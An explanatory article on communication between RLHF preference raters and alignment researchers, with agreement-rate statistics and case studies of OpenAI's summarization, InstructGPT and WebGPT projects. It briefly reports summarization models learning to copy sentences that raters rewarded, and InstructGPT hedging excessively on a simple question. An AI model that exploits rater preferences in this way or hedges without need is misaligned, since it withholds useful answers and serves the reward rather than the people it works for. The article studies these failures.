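# Direct communication between preference raters and alignment researchers

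## How raters and researchers talk, and how their agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly language models, on people's judgments of what the models produce. Paid raters make these judgments. Published papers also call them labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers. Alignment researchers, who work to make AI systems do what people want, decide what the judgments should reflect and write the guidelines that tell raters how to judge. In some projects the two groups talk daily in a shared chat room, while in others they communicate only through a vendor, a company that supplies the raters.

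Little is on record about how raters and researchers talk. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018 and found 45 that appeared to use newly collected human labels. Of those, 38 gave no information about labeler training, which the study defined as practice with feedback or with a chance to ask questions. The papers came from medicine, linguistics and other applied fields, not from RLHF. But Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, counts data collection among the most opaque parts of that field too.

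### From comparisons to a reward model

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two or more outputs and picks the best one. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Lambert notes that they find this far easier than writing a good answer themselves.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to summaries of posts from the website Reddit. Raters chose between pairs of summaries. The team then trained a reward model, a neural network that takes a post x and a summary y and returns a score r(x, y). For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

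−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The term σ(…) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would pick the summary they actually picked. It is 50% when the two summaries have equal scores, 73% when the preferred one leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training therefore raises the preferred summary's score and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly where the reward model had the order wrong. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a second model to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

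This calculation does not include the guidelines, so the reward model reflects the researchers' idea of a good summary only to the extent that the raters understood it and chose accordingly.

Researchers could avoid the problem by doing all the judging themselves, but they don't, mainly because there are too many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832. At an assumed five minutes each, these would take one person about 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. They say they hired raters because they could make only a limited number of comparisons themselves. Researchers still judge a small share of items to learn the task before writing the guidelines and to check the raters afterwards.

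### The channels

Guidelines cover only the questions their writers foresaw. Raters and researchers need some way to contact each other about the rest, and the options differ considerably in speed and in what information they can convey.

| Channel | What passes through it | Direction | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat | Questions about single items, answers, discussion of hard cases | Both ways, and among raters | Minutes to hours |
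| Office hours | Saved-up questions and follow-ups | Both ways, live | At the next session |
| One-to-one call | One rater's points of disagreement with the researchers | Both ways, live | Days to arrange, then at once |
| Question queue | Unclear cases, each with a recorded answer | Rater asks, researcher answers | Hours to days |
| Feedback on completed labels | The researchers' own choice on an item, ideally with reasons | Researcher to rater | At once in training, later for a finished batch |
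| Survey | Opinions on the task, the tools and the pay | Rater to researcher | Weeks or months, often with no reply |
| Relayed batch | Bundled questions and answers, as the vendor selects them | Both ways, through the vendor | A week or more |

Chat is quick, but its answers scroll out of sight, and the next rater with the same problem may never find them. A question queue is slower but keeps answers where other raters can look them up. Unlike either of these, feedback on completed labels reaches raters who are confidently wrong about the guidelines and so will not ask a question in chat or at office hours.

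OpenAI's summarization team communicated with raters through chat, office hours, occasional calls and feedback on labels. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compares direct and relayed contact at IBM. Its raters wrote and corrected conversations for testing chatbots that look up documents, which is a different job from comparing outputs, but the same communication arrangements can be used for both. Seven raters inside IBM had direct contact with the researchers by e-mail, Slack and video call, and got immediate, personal replies. Forty raters at an outside annotation company had relayed contact. They could put questions only to the company's representative, who met the researchers once a week. The researchers returned their answers in a batch, and the representative chose how to pass them on. The external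 raters also responded to the study's survey at a lower rate, with 24 of the 40 filling it in compared with all seven internal raters.

Researchers who hire raters through a vendor can still talk to them directly. Some vendors only recruit the raters, who then join the researchers' own software and chat room. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, hired partly through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge but built their own labeling website and answered questions themselves. Other vendors also relay messages between raters and researchers through their own staff, who may train the raters, check their work and keep their own question log.

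Lambert describes the usual commercial purchase, in which the vendor mediates the collection. Buyer and vendor agree on the instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the first weeks spent largely on calibration. Waiting a week for an answer to a question therefore takes up about a sixth of the contract period.

### One unclear case by two routes

Suppose a tenant writes a long post. The tenant moved out in March, the landlord is keeping a $900 deposit over a stain that was there from the start, and the tenant wants to know whether to go to small-claims court. Summary A reads, "My landlord won't return my $900 deposit. What can I do?" It is accurate but leaves out the stain and the court. Summary B covers everything but says the tenant moved out in May. A rater has to decide which summary is better under guidelines that ask for both accuracy and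 coverage.

The case is invented, but the gap in the guidelines is realistic. OpenAI told raters in its instructions that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Stiennon and colleagues also print a real comparison, hand-picked to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage, in which their raters preferred the inaccurate summary four to three.

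In a shared chat, a rater posts both summaries. A second rater replies that she has been choosing the accurate one in such cases. A researcher answers 35 minutes after the first post that a small error should decide the choice only if it would change what a reader does. Here it would not, so B is the better summary. The second rater now knows she needs to recheck her earlier labels, and everyone else in the chat has seen the rule and the example behind it.

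With a relay, the rater sends the question to a team lead at the vendor. The lead may settle it because the guidelines mention accuracy first, and the researchers never hear of it. Or the lead may add it to a list for Monday's meeting, shortened to "accuracy or coverage?" A researcher who doesn't have the two summaries at hand replies that accuracy usually matters more. The reply reaches the raters on Wednesday. It is a reasonable answer to a different question from the one the rater asked, and it would lead them to choose summary A.

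The delay also means that raters label more items without an answer. If twenty raters each judge 50 items a day, and one item in twenty raises this conflict, they make 300 such labels in six working days, compared with three or four in the 35 minutes in the chat room.

Raters who ask questions in the chat room may get different answers from two researchers on different days, whereas a good team lead combines ten versions of one question and sends everyone the same reply. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also warn that raters who exchange information may anchor on one another's choices or conform to avoid conflict. If no researcher had checked the chat that morning, the other raters might well have adopted the second rater's habit.

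### Random slips and shared misreadings

Raters depart from the researchers' intention for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some departures are random slips, such as when a tired rater overlooks a date or clicks on the wrong side. Because these slips are random, having several raters judge the same comparison and taking the majority choice will correct most of them. If each rater independently makes the researchers' choice 80% of the time, a majority of three makes it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

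When all raters share a misreading, adding raters has the opposite effect and makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose they all believe that a response with any error, however small, must lose. On comparisons like the tenant's, each rater then makes the researchers' choice only by mistake, say 20% of the time, and a majority of three makes it 10% of the time.

Random slips by raters pull the reward model's predicted odds towards even but, given enough data, leave the better output ahead. The reward model can't distinguish a misreading that raters share from a real preference, so it learns the misreading as a preference. Collecting more labels per item corrects for slips, but a shared misreading lasts until someone who knows what was intended notices it and tells the raters.

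Real data seldom cleanly separate raters' independent errors from a shared misreading. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice among three raters instead of a single rater's choice, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 81% if the three had erred independently and equally often on every comparison. The shortfall could be explained by a shared misreading, a mixture of easy and hard comparisons, or noise in the researchers' own choices, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on another part of the data.

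### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Agreement between raters reveals slips but not shared misreadings. Rater–researcher agreement is measured between a rater and a researcher who judged the same items. If every rater prefers the tenant's summary A but the researchers prefer the other summary, the raters agree perfectly with each other, and rater–researcher agreement on that comparison is zero. Many projects also mix in benchmark items, comparisons with a known answer, to check each rater. These catch a shared misreading only if the known answers come from the researchers and not from other raters.

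A raw rate also contains luck. Suppose that a rater recognizes the researchers' choice in a share k of comparisons and guesses in the rest, and that guessing succeeds at a rate c. The observed agreement is then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c).

With two options, chance agreement c is 50%, so an agreement rate of 60% gives a score of (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. With four options, c is 25%, and the same 60% gives (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47. A team would need 73% agreement on two-way comparisons to get the same score as 60% agreement on four-way ones.

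The formula assumes that a guesser picks each option equally often. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa instead estimate c from how often each person gave each answer, and they can mislead when one answer dominates. On one question in Geiger and colleagues' study, labelers gave the right answer 84% of the time on average, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was only 0.10. They strongly advise against relying on alpha for data like theirs. This is less of a problem for two-way preference comparisons if the software shuffles the order of the outputs, because raters should then choose neither position much more often than the other.

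The same judgments can also produce different agreement rates depending on how ties are counted. Suppose a rater and a researcher both judge 100 comparisons. They choose the same output on 60 and opposite outputs on 20, and on the other 20 one of them gives a neutral label. Dropping the ties leaves 60 matches out of 80, or 75%. Counting each tie as half a match gives 70 out of 100, or 70%, which is also the expected rate if the undecided person had to toss a coin. Counting ties as failures gives 60%.

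Published agreement figures change even more when ties are excluded. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which studied language models as stand-ins for human judges, reports 63% agreement between human experts with ties included and 81% without them. *MindTailor* (2026), which used language models to judge emotional-support replies, reports 66% with ties and 82% without for one pair of judges.

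The gap remains after correcting for guessing. When ties are a third option, chance agreement (c) is 33%, and the corrected human figures in Zheng and colleagues are 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without. This is probably because people call ties on close comparisons, so dropping the ties leaves an easier set. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of language models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers, also found that differences in how often judges call a tie change both raw and corrected agreement.

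Some projects settle the question in the interface. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so their percentages should be compared with the 75% in the example, not the 70%.

Even under a single rule, the agreement rate depends on the raters and on how hard the pairs are to compare. In the same OpenAI project, rater–researcher agreement ran from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. A rate of 75% measured on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, so two projects with reported rates of 70% and 75% on samples of that size may have the same true agreement rate.

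## The case for direct contact: OpenAI's summarization work, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarize text, communicating with raters only through Scale AI. The models learned to copy sentences from the original. In a second summarization project in 2020, OpenAI researchers trained the raters themselves and stayed in contact with them throughout. Six people co-wrote both papers, and they describe the change as a response to what went wrong in the first project. They think a reward model learns whatever quality the raters actually judge, so making sure that raters and researchers agree on what makes a good summary is part of the method.

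### How the task reached raters in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. The two style tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way, or in a vividly descriptive one. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each style task, but the main summarization models were trained on 60,000. Raters picked the best of four outputs in every comparison because, after reading a long post, they could judge four summaries of it with little extra reading.

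The researchers sent these comparisons to Scale through a programming interface. Each request contained a prompt and four outputs, and Scale returned a number from 0 to 3. The researchers explained the task with written guidelines and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. According to the brief guidelines for Reddit posts, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. Ziegler and colleagues describe no way for raters to ask them questions.

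Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and had them judge many comparisons. When several of them agreed on a comparison, Scale made it a benchmark item, with their shared choice as the known answer. Scale then mixed the benchmark items into the work of freelance raters, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and filtered out those who did badly. Sometimes it also checked quality against a few labels from the researchers.

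So the researchers' idea of a good summary reached the freelancers through Scale's trusted raters. If the trusted raters had understood the guidelines differently from the researchers, the benchmark items would have reflected the raters' reading, and a freelancer who agreed with the researchers could have failed the check. Ziegler and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

There was also little time to notice problems. The team collected most of its summarization data online, meaning that raters judged outputs from the model while it was still training, and the team repeatedly retrained the reward model on their answers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the project, puts the typical wait for a label at about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that rater's choices.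 The team often discovered a drop in data quality only after a training run had finished.

### How often people agreed in 2019

Scale gave 5% of the comparisons to five raters each, so that the team could estimate agreement. After the data collection, the researchers sampled 100 of these for a check on two tasks, positive sentiment and Reddit summaries, and two of them judged each one. An appendix to the paper gives the share of cases in which two people picked the same output out of four:

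| Who judged | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

In the main text of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues give figures for rater–researcher agreement that differ from the table's, 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main-text figures in their survey. The table's figures, 44% and 38%, are probably the correct ones. The table lists every kind of pair side by side with error margins, and the main-text figures match those it gives for pairs of raters, so someone most likely copied them from the wrong row.

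The slip matters because it hides a difference between the tasks. On sentiment, a rater agreed with a researcher somewhat more often than with another rater. Random mistakes produce this pattern, since a careless rater will match a careful judge more often than another careless one. On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, a pattern that a shared misreading would produce. The eight-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it appeared on the summarization task, where the trained models had a fault that the raters seemed to like, and not on sentiment, where the authors were satisfied with the results.

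Two researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so the raters' task was clearly hard. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to weigh different kinds of defect against each other. A person may know which summary is inaccurate and which leaves something out without having a settled view on which is worse. Ziegler and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for even honest raters, themselves included, to judge consistently, and hard to spot dishonest raters quickly.

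### The models that copied

The summarization models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the model's summary to the one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred a baseline that took the first three sentences of the text over the trained model for 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the articles.

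Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries contained only supported statements. For models trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The guidelines told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so raters who followed them would have rewarded copying.

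This does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI also suggests that raters want to work quickly and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers admit that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior" and attribute the failure to the difficulty of quality control during online collection.

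Feedback on completed labels could have exposed the habit of favoring copied summaries, which a chat room might not have done. A researcher who reviewed twenty of a rater's choices and found that the rater had picked the copied summary every time could have told the rater that copying did not in itself make a summary better, and added a line to the guidelines.

The team could not rely on its evaluations to reveal the problem either, because the same pool of raters compared the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". Raters who reward copying during training will reward it again in the evaluation, so a high score shows only that the model has learned what the raters like. The researchers also judged outputs themselves as a check, but they were uneasy about reporting their own judgments as results and mostly left them out.

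Researchers and the people they hire also disagree in more recent data. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed human votes from MT-Bench, a test set for chatbots. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged the same pairs of answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups disagreed 30.5% of the time. They named opposite winners in 8.5% of the comparisons, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Yet both sets of votes ranked the six chatbots in the same order, so a team that looked only at the ranking would have missed the disagreement. Jha conjectures, but does not test, that the disagreement carries over into reward models because they learn from individual comparisons.

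### The 2020 procedure

The main lesson Ziegler and colleagues drew in 2019 was to collect comparisons in large batches in future, which would leave time for quality control between rounds of training. They did not propose talking to raters more. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and added what they call a "hands-on relationship" with raters. They did so because, according to OpenAI's blog post on the new project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters in the earlier work had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models had reflected this.

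The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They wrote the guidelines for a larger group only after this. The guidelines for a related task, scoring summaries from 1 to 7, also included answers to questions the first few raters had raised.

For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 raters through Scale, Lionbridge and the freelancing platform Upwork. Scale had also supplied raters for the 2019 project, when it trained and checked them itself. The researchers took over that work in 2020.

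New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The reason can matter more than the choice. In the invented case of the tenant's deposit, a rater who picked the short, accurate summary A and saw only that the researchers preferred B might conclude that longer summaries win or that accuracy doesn't count. An explanation that the wrong month would not change what a reader does rules out both conclusions. At the end of training, the researchers kept the raters who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers, but they do not say what those thresholds were.

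In the main phase, raters wrote what they understood from each summary before seeing the post. The researchers found that this revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Raters then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded their confidence. They could also use the website to explain a decision or raise a concern about the question.

Most comparisons went to a single rater, but between 10% and 20% of each rater's work came from a pool shared with other raters. The researchers showed raters where they disagreed on these comparisons to help them improve. To catch misreadings that the raters shared, the researchers also judged some comparisons themselves from time to time and measured each rater's agreement with their judgments. They checked for gradual change too, using comparisons between the same two kinds of summary that appeared in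 most batches. A shift in raters' preference between the two kinds would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant over the months.

Throughout the project, raters could reach the researchers by chat, at office hours and sometimes by video call. Raters also discussed difficult comparisons with each other. The researchers kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

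Stiennon and colleagues list the expense of this data collection among the limitations of their work. They report that it took thousands of hours of raters' time and "significant researcher time", which they don't quantify. They could not afford to have raters also write a comparable number of good summaries, so they did not test whether a model trained directly on such summaries would have performed as well for the same money.

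### What the researchers learned from the raters

The procedure exists mainly to bring raters' judgments into line with the researchers', but in one case the researchers learned from the raters. As in 2019, raters in the new project preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 respectively on the 1-to-7 scale. The researchers were surprised at how badly the human summaries did, and read a sample of the judgments along with the raters' explanations. They concluded that the raters were generally right.

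In the 20 of 143 judgments where the opening sentences won by three points or more, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it. This was probably because the summaries were actually the highlights that news sites print next to an article, often written for someone who has already seen the headline. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, which explained part of the raters' preference.

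In 2019, OpenAI attributed the same preference for copied sentences largely to raters being in a hurry. That may have been partly unfair to the raters, including on the Reddit data, where users summarize their own posts, sometimes with little effort. One of the randomly chosen posts that Ziegler and colleagues print is a long tribute to a singer, with the human-written summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained model copied some sentences from near the start of the post, and a rater could prefer those without having misunderstood anything.

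These cases do not fully explain the 2019 result, since the researchers still had good reason to object to models that did little except copy. But they do suggest that the mismatch arose both because raters had not understood what the researchers wanted and because the researchers had not looked closely at what the raters were seeing. Researchers who receive only a number from 0 to 3 cannot tell these two causes apart.

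### Agreement in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues measured rater–researcher agreement at 77 ± 2% and agreement between researchers at 73 ± 4%. Both figures come from comparisons between summaries by one 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written summaries, because the researchers had judged more of these comparisons than of any other kind. They estimated rater–researcher agreement at 73 ± 3% across all the comparisons they used to train the reward model.

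The difference between 77% and 73% is weak evidence that raters did the job better than the researchers. The margins are one standard error each, so the four-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points and could well be chance. The researchers had also turned away raters who agreed with them too seldom, but had not screened one another in the same way.

Even a real difference would not mean that the raters were better judges. Suppose that each researcher independently makes the choice most researchers would make 84% of the time. Two researchers then agree when both make that choice or both miss it, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. A rater who always made the majority's choice would agree with any one researcher 84% of the time, and a rater who made it 90% of the time would agree 77% of the time. Such a rater is more consistent than a single researcher, perhaps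 after much practice, but is still applying the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues claim less than the two figures might suggest, describing rater–researcher agreement as "nearly as high" as agreement between researchers.

In the project's main result, raters preferred summaries by OpenAI's larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to those written by Reddit users about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. As in 2019, the raters who judged the finished models came from the group whose choices had trained those models, so the same doubt could arise. This time the researchers also judged some of the evaluation comparisons, and they agreed with the raters on 73 ± 3% of them. They checked separately that the models were not winning simply by copying.

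### The two projects compared

Raters chose among four outputs in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the raw figures need the correction for guessing before anyone can compare them. For Reddit summaries it gives the following, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Who judged | 2019, four options | Corrected | 2020, two options | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
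| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 | 73% (all training data) | 0.46 |
| | | | 77% (one model's summaries) | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% (one model's summaries) | 0.46 |

Agreement between raters and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.46, or to 0.54 on the part of the data that the researchers had judged most. Even the smaller rise is about three times its standard error. Agreement between researchers hardly changed. If the task had been easier in 2020, the researchers should also have agreed with each other more, so an easier task is probably not the main explanation.

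The gap between how often raters agreed with each other and how often they agreed with the researchers also suggests improvement. It needs no correction because both rates come from the same project. In 2019, raters agreed with each other eight percentage points more often than with the researchers. In 2020, they agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time. If the raters had shared a misreading on many comparisons, they should have agreed with each other noticeably more often than with the researchers.

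The corrected figures are still approximate. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, traces this form of correction to a coefficient that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, and lists as a limitation that it ignores uneven label distributions and individual bias. Partial knowledge is also a problem when there are four options. A rater who can rule out two bad summaries but must guess between the other two will be right half the time and score 0.33.

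The 2020 figures also leave out ties, while raters in 2019 always had to pick one of the four summaries. If ties had made up a tenth of the 2020 comparisons, counting each as half a match would lower 73% to about 71%, and the corrected score from 0.46 to 0.41. Raters in 2019 were also choosing the best of four bad summaries, which is a different task from comparing two decent ones. The 2019 summaries came from GPT-2 before any training on the task, and when the researchers checked 30 of that model's Reddit summaries for accuracy, only six passed.

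None of these differences looks large enough to explain a rise from 0.17 to 0.46. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including the guidelines, the training, the batches and which raters it kept, so the rise is evidence for the procedure as a whole rather than for conversation with raters in particular.

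## Hiring through a vendor while researchers keep the direct line: InstructGPT and WebGPT

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI published four more projects that relied on paid raters. It recruited through outside companies for at least two of them, but in all four its researchers instructed the raters and checked their work themselves, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done in 2020. No team argued for this division of labor at length. The reasoning was probably that a vendor can find forty capable people faster than a research group can, but only the researchers know what they want the model to do, so they should explain it to the raters.

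### Choosing raters for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models that do what a user asks. Most of the requests they used came from customers trying out earlier versions. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only about 4% asked for a summary. The researchers therefore had to explain to raters what makes a good answer to almost any request.

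For each request, a rater ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons, and one misplaced output can make up to eight of them wrong. Usually only one rater ranked each set of outputs.

OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale. The two companies supplied candidates, and the researchers chose among them with a test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked some model outputs, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also responded to delicate requests, and the researchers graded each response from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it hoped to use these answers to cover a broad range of topics and groups.

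The researchers wanted candidates to agree with their own flags and rankings 75% of the time and to earn a grade of 6 out of 7 for written responses. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. The cutoff for rankings was slightly above the 73% agreement between OpenAI's own researchers in 2020, although the tasks were different. As in 2020, rejecting candidates who disagreed with the researchers would also tend to raise later agreement figures, with or without a chat room.

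### What the guidelines left open

Under the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations, raters were to favor outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, they were usually to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. They were to favor the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

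Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a carpet. One output explains the method well but gets the melting point of wax slightly wrong, and the other only recommends a professional cleaner. The first output is better. A similarly small error would matter more if the user had asked how to treat a serious burn. If the user asks how to remove a splinter, raters have to decide whether that is medical advice, and forty raters may not all agree.

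OpenAI's researchers trained the raters and gave them detailed written instructions, then answered their questions about such edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues list these answers and the instructions among the reasons the model reflects their own preferences as well as the raters'.

Ouyang and colleagues also changed the guidelines during the project, partly to fix confusing or inconsistent wording. The largest change was that raters were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who missed this change would have confidently kept making the wrong choice. The researchers do not describe how they told raters about it.

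The researchers initially asked raters whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Raters had to guess what an unknown customer had wanted. The researchers usually knew no more about the customer than the raters did, so the researchers' answers in the chat room could make the ratings more consistent without making them correct.

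Direct contact can also pass on the researchers' own mistakes. InstructGPT sometimes hedged far too much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect they partly caused this by telling raters to reward outputs that admit uncertainty. If so, the raters understood and followed the instruction, so more explanation would not have helped. It might have helped if a rater had noticed the pattern and objected.

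### The price of a small team

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because this "facilitates high-bandwidth communication" with people who do the work full-time. If each of 40 raters asked, for example, two questions a day and each answer took five minutes, answering them all would take one researcher almost seven hours, or a full working day. Four hundred raters would need ten researchers, or somewhat fewer if many of the questions were the same.

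Even with only 40 raters, some questions may have had to wait because of time zones. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and 9 a.m. in Manila is early evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The paper doesn't report response times.

The researchers acknowledge that 40 mostly English-speaking contractors do not represent everyone who will use the model. To test how much the results depended on particular raters, they divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so individual quirks lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. But all five groups had passed the same test, read the same guidelines and had access to the same chat room, so the experiment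 could not show whether the whole team shared a standard that outsiders would reject.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and for raters hired without the screening test the figure was 77.3%. These figures also can't reveal a misreading that the raters share. Only agreement between raters and researchers could, and Ouyang and colleagues mention measuring that only in the screening test.

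The InstructGPT researchers also encouraged raters to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, but didn't explain how ties counted toward the 72.6% agreement rate. If they left ties out or counted them as half a match, the rate becomes 0.45 after the correction for guessing. If a tie was a third option on which both raters had to agree, it becomes 0.59.

### WebGPT: more procedure, less recorded conversation

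In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quotations from the pages it found. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters spent about ten minutes comparing each pair of answers, and also answered questions themselves to give the model examples to imitate.

The team began with freelancers from Upwork and then expanded through the vendor Surge AI. Ten Upwork contractors supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 Surge contractors supplied about 75%. Five of the contractors supplied about half of the data, so one misinformed rater among them could have affected about a tenth of it. But the researchers also needed to reach an understanding with only those five people to cover half of the data.

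Raters received a video and a detailed instruction document. They then did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the raters. At ten minutes per comparison, the judging would take one researcher about 17 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a check that can catch a misreading the raters share.

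WebGPT mentions no chat room, office hours or calls in its account of the data collection, so it is not evidence that such channels work. Raters may have had some of these anyway, since five people worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT.

The team does describe a procedure that left raters with less to ask about. For each answer, raters judged whether its sources were trustworthy, then marked how well the sources supported each claim and how relevant the claim was. They had to determine only whether a claim was common knowledge or had a reliable source, not whether it was true. This prevented disagreements caused by one rater searching the web longer than another.

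Raters then gave an overall verdict, using their own judgment and a rough order of priority. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. OpenAI's 2020 guidelines set no such order. An explicit order may lead to the wrong verdict in an unusual case, but it gives raters who would never ask a question the same guidance as those who would.

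Only the overall verdict went into training. For most of the project, the intermediate steps were required in just 10% of comparisons, and using them as extra training data did not significantly improve the reward model. They probably helped mainly by directing raters' attention. The researchers also watched how raters used the form, and near the end they removed a button for flagging questions that made no sense or should not be answered, because they felt raters were overusing it.

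Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. As in 2020, this pattern gives no sign that many raters misread the task in the same way. The one-point difference means little, particularly with only about 100 shared comparisons. The team does not give separate figures for the Upwork and Surge raters, so readers can't tell whether the vendor's recruits understood the task as well as the freelancers did.

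When one person called a tie and the other chose an answer, Nakano and colleagues counted half a match, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons with ties. If one comparison in ten had such a split and two people never both called a tie, leaving out ties would raise WebGPT's 74% to about 77%. Rater–researcher agreement for WebGPT was therefore probably at least as high as the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for their training data, although the tasks and raters differed.

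### What the raters thought

Both teams asked raters how much they agreed with the same five statements about their work. For InstructGPT, 19 people responded, fewer than half of the roughly 40 raters:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made the task clear | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0% | 0% |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 57.9% | 36.8% | 5.3% | 0% |
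| The task was repetitive | 0% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| The pay was fair | 47.4% | 42.1% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 0% |

None of the statements was about communication. Ouyang and colleagues report in the accompanying text that raters appreciated the researchers' helpfulness and "level of communication", but they print no comments and do not say how many raters felt this way. The unanimous answer that the instructions were clear is limited evidence that raters understood them, because raters who all misread the guidelines in the same way would also find them clear.

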